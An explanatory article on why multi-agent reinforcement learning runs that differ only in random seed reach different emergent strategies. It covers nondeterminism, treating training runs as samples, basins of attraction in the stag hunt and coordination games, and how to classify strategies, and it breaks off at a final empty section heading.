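# Seed-to-seed variability of emergent strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

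## What changes when only the random seed changes?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as players in a game or robots in a warehouse, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Training sometimes produces emergent strategies, which are behaviours that nobody programmed, such as a division of labour or a trick for beating an opponent. Training also uses random numbers at nearly every step, and a program generates them from one starting number, called the seed. Changing only the seed can produce agents that behave quite differently, and these differences are called seed-to-seed variability. This matters when drawing conclusions from an emergent strategy, because a strategy seen once may be either what the task nearly always produces or an accident of that run.

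### Learning alongside other learners

An agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the policy. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over one episode, such as a single game. Many algorithms count later rewards less and maximise the discounted sum $G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high returns become more probable. Training starts from random weights, so the agent behaves randomly at first.

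With more than one learner, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do at once. The usual formal model is the stochastic game, in which the next state follows a distribution $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and agent $i$ receives $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N, s')$. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates the consequence with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, B's best reply is paper. Once A's learning moves it away from rock, B's best reply changes too, so B's task appears to drift even though the rules are the same. B's adjustments then change A's task, which gives a small early difference between two runs many chances to grow.

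Shared rewards are another way for chance to affect what agents learn. Maisonhaute and colleagues give an example in which two agents, A and B, collect resources for a common reward, and A walks away from a resource just as B picks one up. The reward is positive, so the algorithm may reinforce A's walking away, and a coincidence can become a habit.

Much of this training is self-play, which can mean that an agent learns against copies of itself or, more broadly, that agents with the same learning algorithm learn together. In both cases, an agent's partners and opponents come from its own training run.

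In a hypothetical task, four robots must move boxes from one room to a shelf in the next, through a doorway wide enough for one robot. All four receive a reward of 1 whenever a box reaches the shelf. They might learn to take turns, each carrying its own boxes through when the doorway is clear. They might also learn a relay, in which one robot stays in the doorway, takes boxes from the robots behind it and passes them to a robot on the shelf side. The robots are rewarded only for deliveries, so the relay would be an emergent strategy. It could start when a robot happens to be in the doorway as a teammate makes a delivery. The algorithm reinforces staying there, and with the doorway blocked, the other robots begin to earn reward by handing boxes over. In a run with a different seed, no robot may be in the doorway at the right moment, and the robots may learn to take turns first. Either strategy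 can last if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no robot can gain by changing only its own behavior.

### What the seed fixes

A random number generator in a computer is a fixed calculation. Started from the same seed, it produces the same sequence every time. In a multi-agent training run that sequence typically decides

- the initial weights of every network;
- which action each agent takes when its policy allows several, including deliberate exploratory moves;
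- the layout of the environment in each episode, such as where the boxes and robots start;
- the order of the data, meaning which layouts come up when and which stored experiences the algorithm learns from next;
- who meets whom, where training matches agents from a larger pool.

Programs differ in how much of their randomness a single seed controls. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained single agents in small grid worlds with a seed that fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the sampling of actions. In the multi-agent simulations of *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), the seed also determines the agents' placements, the phases of their decisions and how ties are broken. A seed has no meaning outside its program, and seeds close in value, such as 7 and 8, do not produce more similar runs than seeds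 far apart.

Runs can still diverge when only some of the random streams are fixed. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that made the same exploratory moves at the same time steps but soon reached different states, because the environment had its own randomness. From those states, the same moves led to different outcomes. Parallel computing also makes it harder to control randomness. *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026), a study of the card game Schnapsen, spread its games over isolated worker processes, which a single global seed could not control. It gave each game its own seed, calculated from a starting number plus the game's index.

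### When one seed gives two results

If a program performs every step in a strict order, the seed fully determines the result. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover, five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. The five same-seed runs produced identical weights at every checkpoint. With different seeds, no checkpoints matched, and the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean.

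Many training programs have no such strict order. One reason is that computers round after every arithmetic operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum over thousands of parallel lanes, and different hardware combines the parts in different orders. As *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains, a run can therefore repeat exactly on its own GPU but give different results on another GPU model. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, says that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms, or between a GPU and an ordinary processor.

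Timing is another reason. When Haridevan and colleagues let the controller and the simulator exchange messages asynchronously, actions took effect after a varying number of physics steps, and repeated flights from the same starting state drifted apart. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that scheduling inside a single GPU may similarly reorder the updates of a parallel simulator, so that differences in the last binary digits spread through thousands of simulated environments. The same problem arises when asynchronous workers send experience to a shared learner in whatever order they finish.

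Even with a fixed seed, rounding differences can change the behaviour a model learns. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers, and measured how often it admitted a failed attempt. They kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the program divided each batch before summing, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such configurations, the rate of admission ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the share of solved puzzles stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating one configuration gave bit-for-bit identical results in all five runs.

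Runs can also diverge partway through training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times to step 300, changing only the later random sampling. In the most variable of eight such tests, final admission ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. Variation appears to depend a good deal on how firmly training determines a behaviour. A neutral phrase that appeared in the training examples without any rule for its use later occurred at rates between 0 and 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

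These were single models without learning partners, so the numbers do not carry over to groups of agents. The incentives also differ. Admitting failure earned the model no reward, whereas a relay that moves more boxes than turn-taking earns more, and training will favour it to that extent. The results are probably more comparable to strategies that earn about the same return, because the reward then does little to favour either one.

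Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, directly checked whether multi-agent training with the same seed gives the same results on two machines. They built twenty environments in which agents partly cooperate and partly compete, and split their training runs between two rented cloud machines. One machine ran seeds 99, 103, 104 and 105, and the other ran seeds 99, 100, 101 and 102, with seed 99 deliberately included on both. For seed 99, both machines completed 267 of the same combinations of algorithm, environment and reward setting, and the outputs were bit-identical in every one. Of these combinations, 202 used the paper's own training code and 65 used an outside library.

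The result shows that multi-agent learning does not by itself prevent runs with the same seed from being repeatable, but the test conditions were favourable. Every run used one process and one GPU, and the rented machines all had the same GPU model, the RTX 5090, so the check did not cover mixed hardware or asynchronous workers. A few of the 267 combinations also involved fixed policies, such as random play and tit-for-tat, which have no learning process that could diverge.

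The two lists have eight entries but only seven different seeds, so they provide seven observations. Rerunning a seed on software that repeats runs exactly tests the software but adds no information about how training turns out. If the software does not repeat runs exactly, "seed 99 produces the relay" describes one run on one machine, and the next run with seed 99 may end in turn-taking.

### What counts as one observation

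Suppose a researcher trains the four robots ten times, using a different seed each time, and then tests each trained group on 100 episodes. This produces 10 × 4 × 100 = 4,000 records, one for each robot in each episode. These records mix three kinds of variation.

Trained groups differ between runs, with some using the relay and others taking turns. Robots also differ within a run, and this difference is often part of the strategy. A relay needs one robot in the doorway and three elsewhere. If all ten runs produced the relay, only 1,000 of the 4,000 robot records would show doorway-keeping, and reporting that "25% of agents keep the doorway" would hide the fact that the strategy arose in every run. Episodes differ too, because boxes start in new places and the policies still choose some actions at random.

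These levels are easy to confuse in real data. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Atari video games with ten seeds each and played 100 test games with every trained agent. For one algorithm on Q\*bert, the scores of a single trained agent fell into two clusters. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared when they pooled the agents from all ten seeds. A histogram of pooled scores might look much the same for both games, but on Q\*bert a single agent has good and bad games, while on Space Invaders training has produced different agents.

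Reveron-Fonseca measured how much of the variation between seeds came from evaluation and how much from training by replaying each saved policy three times with new random numbers. For the average test score of agents with a memory, the randomness of a single evaluation accounted for only 16% of the variance between seeds, and the rest reflected real differences between the trained agents. The yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was far less stable, and replaying the same weights changed it for 8 of 30 runs. A verdict on whether a run contains a relay could be just as unstable if the rule for recognising one has a sharp threshold.

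More test episodes cure that fragility, but they cannot replace training runs. With $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ test maps and $n_r$ evaluations on each map, Reveron-Fonseca gives the variance of the average score on a fixed set of maps as

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

The number of seeds divides every term. Maps and evaluations leave the first term untouched, so no amount of testing will shrink it.

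In the robot example, say the relay appears in 4 of 10 runs, and in those runs the group uses it in every episode. Then 1,600 of the 4,000 records, or 40%, show a relay. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 4000}$, or 0.8 percentage points, if the records are treated as independent, and $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 10}$, or 15.5 points, if the runs are. The first figure is too small by a factor of twenty because the records within a run are not independent. All 400 come from the same initial weights and the same chance events early in training, and the four robots adapted to one another throughout, so if the first record shows a relay, the other 399 do too.

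A standard formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two records from the same run, then $N$ records in groups of $m$ are equivalent to $N / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Whether a run ended in a relay is the same for all of its records, so $\rho = 1$ and the 4,000 records are equivalent to ten. A graded measure, such as the share of boxes that change hands, may have a lower correlation. Even at $\rho = 0.1$, the 4,000 records are equivalent to about 98, and more test episodes from the same ten runs could not raise that above 100.

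Each training run therefore counts as one sample. Feng and colleagues use the training run as their main unit of analysis, as does Reveron-Fonseca, who writes that "maps are not replicates". The 100 episodes and the four robots are still useful because they let researchers judge each run with confidence.

The recurrence frequency of a strategy is the share of independently seeded training runs in which it appears. It is more informative when reported with the count, such as 4 of 10, because 40% could also mean 2 of 5 or 400 of 1,000. The frequency estimates the probability that another run with a new seed would produce the strategy, given the same algorithm, reward, environment and training length. That probability may change if any of these conditions change.

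Two questions follow. The first is how often the strategies that researchers have reported appear across seeds, and how precisely that frequency is known. The second is what the frequency implies about a strategy's cause. Suppose the relay turns out to be undesirable because a robot parked in the doorway blocks the way out in an emergency. The reward may be at fault, since it counts boxes on the shelf but doesn't penalize a blocked door. Or training may have covered too few situations. If more layouts had required robots to leave the room quickly, the parked robot would have reduced the number of boxes the group shelved, and the relay might never have developed. The frequency alone may not distinguish these causes, even if 10 of 10 seeds seems to point to the reward and 2 of 10 to the limited training situations.

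## Why can the same game end in different strategies?

Learning algorithms of this kind shift each agent's behaviour in small steps towards whatever earns more reward given what the others currently do, and the agent stops shifting when no small change would earn more. In the box-moving task, the robots can settle on either the relay or turn-taking, because both can be equilibria. Which one a run reaches depends on its starting point and on chance events during training.

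An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends in that equilibrium. The term comes from a picture of rain on hills, where water that falls on one side of a ridge runs into one lake and water that falls a metre away may run into another. If the seed sets the starting point and learning is otherwise deterministic, a strategy's recurrence frequency is the probability of starting in its basin.

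*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) analyzes how the starting point determines the outcome under replicator dynamics, a simple model of learning in which an action gains probability when it earns more than the agent's average. If action $x$ has probability $p_x$ and expected payoff $u_x$, and $\bar u$ is the average payoff, then $p_x$ changes at the rate $p_x(u_x - \bar u)$. Each starting point leads to one resting point in linear congestion games, where players share resources whose payoffs fall linearly with use, and in networks of coordination games, where each linked pair receives equal payoffs. If the start is chosen uniformly at random, the probability of reaching a resting point is proportional to the volume of its basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. Unstable equilibria, from which the slightest disturbance can drive learning away,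 have basins with a combined volume of zero. Stable equilibria may also have very small basins, as *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* points out, so a proof that a strategy is a stable equilibrium does not show that training will often find it.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt has only two choices, so its basins can be calculated exactly. Two hunters decide separately whether to pursue a stag, which takes both to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the payoffs below, with several values of $c$. Each entry is the payoff to the hunter named on the left.

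| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | $a = 4$ | $c = -5$ |
| Hunts hare | $b = 3$ | $d = 1$ |

Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting the hare. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the probabilities with which the two hunters choose the stag. Hunter 1 expects $a\theta_2 + c(1-\theta_2)$ from the stag and $b\theta_2 + d(1-\theta_2)$ from the hare, so the stag pays more when

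$$\theta_2 > \frac{d-c}{(a-b)+(d-c)} = \frac{1}{1+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{a-b}{d-c}.$$

The ratio $\epsilon$ is what a hunter gains by choosing the stag when the partner also chooses it, divided by what the hunter loses when the partner does not. Here the gain is 1 and the loss is 6, so $\epsilon = 1/6$. The stag is worth pursuing only if the probability that the partner joins is above 6/7, or about 86%.

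Policy gradient algorithms, a widely used type of learning method, adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff. In this game, $\theta_1$ rises while $\theta_2$ is above 6/7 and falls while $\theta_2$ is below 6/7, and $\theta_2$ responds to $\theta_1$ in the same way.

Every possible start is a point in a square, with $\theta_1$ along one side and $\theta_2$ along the other. If both probabilities start below the threshold, both fall, and the run ends with two hare hunters. These starts fill a smaller square with sides of length $1/(1+\epsilon)$. Tang and colleagues draw the start uniformly from the whole square, so the probability of ending at the stag cannot exceed the remaining area:

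$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+\epsilon)^2} = \frac{2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1+2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}.$$

This is their Theorem 1. It is an upper bound because the remaining area includes starts where only one hunter is above the threshold, and most of those fail. Suppose $\theta_1 = 0.95$ and $\theta_2 = 0.30$. Hunter 2 shifts towards hunting the stag because its partner is reliable, but hunter 1 shifts away from it because hunter 2 is not. Hunter 1 drops below the threshold long before hunter 2 reaches it, and both end up hunting hares.

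If both hunters learn at the same speed and in very small steps, the basin can also be calculated exactly. Let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ exceed the threshold. Then $u$ changes at a rate proportional to $v$, and $v$ changes at a rate proportional to $u$, with the same constant. The sum $u+v$ therefore grows away from zero while the difference $u-v$ shrinks, so the run ends at the stag only if the sum starts out positive. This means the starting point must satisfy $\theta_1+\theta_2 > 2/(1+\epsilon)$, which is a triangle of area $2\epsilon^2/(1+\epsilon)^2$ in one corner of the square.

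| Payoff $c$ for hunting the stag alone | Threshold for the partner | Ceiling from Theorem 1 | Exact share of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 98% | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% | 0.02% |

The stag equilibrium gives each hunter four times the reward of the hare equilibrium, but its basin of attraction is far smaller. The payoff $c$ shrinks that basin, yet neither hunter receives it at either equilibrium, because both make the same choice there. Two tasks could therefore have identical rewards for every finished strategy and still differ two-hundredfold in how often training reaches the better one.

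The outcome also depends on how training is set up. Many self-play systems train one network to play both sides. Both hunters then start with the same $\theta$, and the run ends with both hunting the stag whenever $\theta$ is above the threshold. At $c = -5$, this happens for 14% of starts, compared with 4.1% for two separate learners.

Tang and colleagues also tested the prediction with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, using ten seeds and the four values of $c$ in the table. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and reached it less often as $c$ fell. These results support the direction of the effect, but ten seeds can only measure frequency in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse to check a ceiling of 4% or 2%. The agents also played ten rounds per episode and observed both actions from the previous round, so they could learn to respond to each other, which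 the single probability in the theorem does not allow.

### Changing the reward changes the odds

If payoffs determine the size of a basin, changing them should make a rare strategy easier to find. Tang and colleagues use this idea in a method called reward randomization. They replace the four payoffs with random numbers, train a pair of policies on the altered game and test the pair in the original one. They repeat this $N$ times and keep the best pair.

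For payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, their Theorem 2 shows that at least one of the $N$ attempts finds the stag equilibrium with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$, whatever the original payoffs. This lower bound is 40% for one attempt, 92% for five and 99.4% for ten.

Two kinds of draw account for most of the 40%. In a quarter of the draws, the stag gives a higher reward whatever the partner does, and both agents learn to hunt it from any start. In another quarter, each agent does best by matching its partner, as in the original game. The stag and the hare are equally likely to have the larger basin, so half of these draws end at the stag. For agents that learn in small steps at the same speed, the total is 1/4 + 1/8, or 37.5%, slightly less than the theorem's figure. The proof appears to also count some draws in which the agents do best by choosing differently. In those draws, both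 may move towards the stag at first, but one later turns back. The correction hardly matters in practice, since it lowers the guarantee for ten attempts from 99.4% to 99.1%.

With $c = -100$, by comparison, ten ordinary runs have at most an 18% chance of finding the stag even once. The learning algorithm and the distribution of starting points are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward. Under the original payoffs, runs rarely find the stag even though it gives the highest reward.

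### Conventions chosen by chance

Sometimes two strategies earn the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a game in which two agents each choose between two actions, and both receive 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's worth, called a Q-value, and after taking an action moves that action's Q-value part of the way towards the reward received. The agents chose almost at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the higher Q-value.

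While both agents choose at random, both actions earn an average of 5. If the agents happen to match on the first action a few times early on, their estimates of it rise, so both choose it more often and match on it more often. The agents in the experiment soon coordinated, and they reached each of the two equilibria in about half of 100 trials.

Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The two conventions are equivalent in the game, but each run has to settle on one. If swapping the names of the two actions changes nothing about the game or the algorithm, the two conventions must be equally likely. Similarly, each of five interchangeable conventions would appear in a fifth of runs.

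The robots' relay has the same kind of symmetry if the robots are identical and the layouts favour none of them. Each robot should then keep the doorway in about a quarter of the runs that produce a relay. The recurrence frequency may be 10 of 10 for "some robot keeps the doorway" but only 2 of 10 for "robot 3 keeps the doorway". If robot 3 kept the doorway in all ten runs, a researcher should look for something in the layouts or the code that treats it differently.

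### Early experience that later learning does not correct

Claus and Boutilier also measured how often agents find the best outcome when a failed attempt is penalized. In their penalty game, each agent has three actions. Both agents receive 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both receive a penalty $k$, which is zero or negative. Both receive 0 for all other combinations.

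Early in training, the partner chooses more or less at random. The first and third actions then each earn $(10 + k)/3$ on average, while the safe second action earns 2/3. With no penalty ($k = 0$), the first and third actions average 3.3 and look much better than the safe one. With $k = -100$ they average −30, and the agents learn to avoid them before they have had a chance to coordinate on either. The averages for all three actions are equal at $k = -8$. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials and found that agents were less likely to reach one of the two best equilibria as the penalty grew. At $k = -100$, they describe convergence to the safe equilibrium as virtually assured.

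Some of the agents learned the value of every combination of their own and their partner's actions. They could still end up at the safe equilibrium when their learned values showed a better one, because neither agent could reach it alone. With a penalty of 10, ordinary exploration sometimes led to the best outcome and sometimes to the safe one. Two versions of a rule that gave extra weight to actions that would yield a high reward if the partner cooperated led to the best outcome every time.

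In the climbing game, another of their examples, the agents pass through several strategies before they settle. They begin with a pair of actions that has a reward of 5. Agent B then switches to an action that raises the reward to 6, and agent A switches to one that raises it to 7. They stay there, although another pair has a reward of 11, because both receive −30 if only one of them switches to its action in that pair.

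In these games the agents stop at an equilibrium. Learning can also stop short of one, because the agents never try an action that would give them a higher payoff. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen to firms that set prices by Q-learning. In their model, the firms repeatedly pick prices from the same list. Each firm keeps a table that holds a value for each price in each situation, where a situation is the set of prices all the firms charged in the previous round. Until a fixed deadline, the firms choose partly at random, favouring prices with higher values. After that, each firm always charges the price with the highest value for the current situation.

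Suppose every table starts at zero and, by chance, all the firms charge the same high price in every period before the deadline. The price earns a profit, so its value rises. A firm that undercut the others might have earned more, but no firm tried it, so its value is still zero. From the deadline on, every firm charges the high price. The firms only revise the values of prices they actually charge, so the price they happened to charge during the exploration phase becomes permanent.

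Chica and colleagues put a lower bound on the probability of this outcome. Suppose there are $m+1$ prices and all the firms have charged the high price so far. The probability that firm $i$ charges it again in period $t$ is then at least

$$q_{i,t} = \frac{e^{v_{i,t}/\tau_t}}{e^{v_{i,t}/\tau_t} + m}.$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is a minimum for the value firm $i$ has learned for the high price by period $t$, and the temperature $\tau_t$ controls how random the choices are. The bound is the product of these factors over every firm and every period before the deadline. Higher profits, faster learning and less random choice all raise it.

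However, the bound is very small. Each firm contributes a factor of $1/(m+1)$ in each of the first two periods, so with two firms and ten prices the bound is at most 1 in 10,000. It covers only one of the many sequences of choices that could lead to the same price. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in can happen, but simulations are needed to find how often it does.

Chica and colleagues extend the argument from high prices to any price at which all firms earn a profit, including the competitive price (the equilibrium price of a single round). The same firms with the same blank tables can therefore lock in high prices in one run and competitive prices in another. If the exploration phase is long enough, the lower bound is larger for the high price, but this does not show which outcome is more common. Where competition drives profits to zero, the argument does not apply to the competitive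 price, because its value stays at zero like all the others.

The seed can also determine the outcome before the firms set their first prices. Chica and colleagues show that if the tables start with random values and the firms learn little before the deadline, the initial ranking of prices can persist no matter which prices the firms try. They also cite simulations in which firms updated the values of prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned. Those firms priced competitively, which fits the explanation that lock-in depends on untried alternatives.

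### Noise that carries runs out of a basin

Chance can also matter after the start of training and the exploration phase. In many systems, agents keep exploring throughout training, and random fluctuations can carry a run from one basin of attraction into another. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, separated this effect from that of early chance by training the same kind of agent with and without the fluctuations.

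Their agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, both agents receive 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator receives more than 1, and the cooperator receives less than 0. Each agent remembers the previous round. Three pairs of strategies can be stable:

- In All-Defect, both agents always defect.
- In Grim Trigger, an agent cooperates only if both cooperated in the previous round.
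- In Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an agent cooperates if both made the same choice in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

Only Win-Stay, Lose-Shift supports cooperation that survives mistakes. If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate again. Under Grim Trigger, a single accident usually leads to continued defection.

Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by letting the agents learn from exact averages instead of individual experiences, so that only the initial Q-values were random. They used 250 random starts for each combination of settings. The share of starts that led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift peaked at 40–50%, and reached that level only when the learning rate and the exploration rate were both small. When agents completely replaced their old estimates at every update, at most 4 of the 256 possible strategy pairs (1/64) led to it.

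The researchers then restored the noise by letting the agents learn from batches of a few thousand actual rounds. In 1,000 runs with random starts and a learning rate of 0.3, the share that reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose to over 80%. Without noise, more than half of the starts at that learning rate had ended in All-Defect. In further tests, the share that reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift came close to 100% for many combinations of settings, though a high exploration rate kept it low.

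During training, the shares of runs in All-Defect and Grim Trigger first rose and then fell, while the share in Win-Stay, Lose-Shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that this is because noise dislodges agents from the first two strategies more easily than from the third. If so, each strategy's frequency would depend less on how many starts lie in its basin and more on how hard that basin is to leave. They have no formal theory of this noise, and they tested only one exploration method, in which the agent takes a random action with a fixed probability.

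Random exploration can make a strategy more or less common. In Chica and colleagues' study, the firms stop exploring at the deadline, so an early accident can become permanent. In Barfuss and Meylahn's study, the agents never stop exploring, and in most runs they eventually abandon the less stable strategies.

### From payoff tables to deep networks

These models describe a policy with a few numbers, whereas a deep network may have millions of weights. A basin is then a region in a space with millions of dimensions, and researchers cannot calculate its volume from the payoffs. In Tang and colleagues' theorem, each hunter's starting probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but networks often start with nearly equal probabilities for all actions. In the stag hunt, that puts both hunters near 0.5, well inside the hare's basin for every value of $c$ in the table. A run could then reach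 the stag only through noise during training, so the stag's frequency might be even lower than the exact shares calculated above.

Networks also generalise across prices. Learning updates a table one entry at a time, and the lock-in theorem relies on an untried price keeping its initial estimated value. In a network, the same weights determine the estimates for many prices, so learning about one price shifts the estimates for others. This might lead the agent to discover that undercutting is profitable, or it might make undercutting look worse than it is.

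Basins of attraction also depend on the learning rule. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) compares replicator dynamics with best-response dynamics, in which some members of a large population are always switching to the action with the highest current payoff. The two rules have identical basins in symmetric games with two actions, but their basins can differ when there are three. Golman and Page construct a game with two stable outcomes, everyone playing action 1 or everyone playing action 2, and a third action whose payoff is always zero. At most starting points, the first two actions have negative payoffs. Under best-response dynamics, the population therefore moves to action 3 and later to action 2. Under replicator dynamics, action 2 does so badly at first that it nearly disappears, and action 1 takes over. Adjusting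 the payoffs can make the share of starting points from which both rules reach the same outcome arbitrarily small. Basins calculated for one algorithm may therefore be poor predictors of another algorithm's outcomes, even when the equilibria are the same.

Learning also does not always settle. In rock-paper-scissors, replicator dynamics can cycle indefinitely, so the strategy found at the end of training may depend on when training stopped. In tasks with many situations, the value of an action taken now also depends on whether the agents will coordinate later, a difficulty that Claus and Boutilier left open.

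Still, some of the same patterns appear when the policies are neural networks. Tang and colleagues trained agents on Monster-Hunt, a game on a 5-by-5 grid in which a monster follows the nearest agent. Two agents that catch it together receive 5 each, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. Ordinary policy gradient training produced a lower-reward strategy, as in the stag hunt, while reward randomization followed by further training on the original reward found the best cooperative strategy. Even under a fixed reward, chance affected which strategy the agents learned. With one altered reward, which rewarded meeting the monster alone and gave nothing for apples, the agents often learned to stand together in one square and wait for the monster. Occasionally they learned the better strategy of meeting first and then walking towards the monster together.

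In a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells, an accident during training ended cooperation between two agents. The agents first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one happened to eat part of the other and received a large reward. Its policy became more aggressive, and eventually the agents kept apart and hunted alone. In some ordinary runs, agents learned to cooperate when they lost reward for losing mass. Without that penalty, neither several ordinary runs in parallel nor a method that rewards exploration found any cooperative strategy. These experiments show that accidents and rewards can change which strategies deep networks learn, too, but Tang and colleagues used only three seeds, so the results give only a rough idea of how often this happens.

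## When do two runs count as having found the same strategy?

To report that a relay appeared in 4 of 10 runs, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a run contains one. In the box-moving task, the rule might be that at least half of the boxes change hands in the doorway. A run in which 45% of them do would not count as a relay under that rule, but it would if the cut-off were 40%.

To decide whether two runs found the same strategy, researchers can set a threshold on a statistic they choose by hand, such as how far hide-and-seek players move objects, whether pricing algorithms punish a forced price cut, or whether simulated agents form traveling bands. They can also record the choice a trained group makes most often, use an algorithm to sort behaviour into categories, or pair agents from different runs and see how well they work together. These methods can give different frequencies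 for a strategy across the same runs.

### Why returns are not enough

Two runs can earn exactly the same reward with different conventions, so comparing returns, though simpler, can't establish that they found the same strategy. In competitive games, the win rate against a training partner can also stay the same when skill changes, because both players may get better or worse together.

In *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), two agents paint the tiles they walk over on a 10-by-10 grid and can lock a tile permanently. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents trained against each other with PPO. After 8,000 episodes, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 episodes, it won only 21.6%, although its win rate against its training partner had stayed near 50% throughout. Singh attributes the drop to each agent specialising in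 countering the other and becoming worse at playing anyone else. The collapse appears to come from a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Singh then replaced the training partner with a random player in 20% of episodes and trained with ten seeds. The agents now won 77.1% of their games against the random player on average, but individual seeds ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. Four seeds had nearly identical self-play win rates, between 55.4% and 56.1%, but against the random player two of them won about 56% of their games and the other two won 76% and 81%. Singh thinks the weakest seeds were just learning more slowly. If so, they may have been heading toward the same strategy. Win rates can't show whether they were, even against an outside opponent, because they measure only how well an agent plays.

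### Choosing a rule and a threshold

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which the strategies are easy to name. Two agents move around a plane with four equally good landmarks and receive a reward of 2 if they meet at one. The researchers ran five experiments with four seeds each and tested each of the 20 trained pairs for 20 episodes. The table gives the landmark where each pair met most often. An asterisk marks pairs that met at a second landmark in some episodes.

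| Experiment | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | South* | West* | East | 4 |
| 2 | South* | East | North* | South | 3 |
| 3 | West | South | North | South | 3 |
| 4 | East* | South | West* | East | 3 |
| 5 | West | West | West* | West | 1 |

Chance would produce much the same picture, although Teiletche and colleagues see this as evidence that self-play often collapses to a few conventions. If every seed picked a landmark at random, four seeds would cover all four landmarks with probability $4!/4^4$, or 9.4%, and would all agree with probability $4/4^4$, or 1.6%. On average they would cover $4(1 - (3/4)^4) = 2.73$ landmarks, and the experiments averaged 2.8. The unanimous fifth experiment is a little surprising, but the chance of at least one such result in five experiments is 7.6%. Over all 20 runs, West came up 7 times, South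 6, East 4 and North 3, which is well within the variation expected from equal probabilities. The researchers are right that a handful of seeds will usually miss some conventions, but these runs do not show that training makes any landmark more likely than the others.

The frequencies also depend on how the rule treats the seven pairs that split their meetings between two landmarks. South is the most frequent choice in 6 of 20 runs, the only choice in 4, and chosen at least once in 9. All three counts come from the same test episodes.

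How finely a researcher describes a strategy matters just as much. Teiletche and colleagues also trained 20 pairs on Overcooked, a cooking game in which two chefs put onions in a pot, start it, fetch a dish, scoop the soup and serve it, with a reward for each subtask. In every run, fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up between 68% and 96% of the subtasks the pair completed, and serving made up 0%. "The chefs mostly handle onions" is therefore true of all 20 runs. But the chefs started the pot in only 12 runs and scooped soup in only 9. A researcher who chooses the description after looking at the runs can make the same behaviour look universal or uncommon, which is a good reason to choose the description beforehand.

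### When the rule makes mistakes

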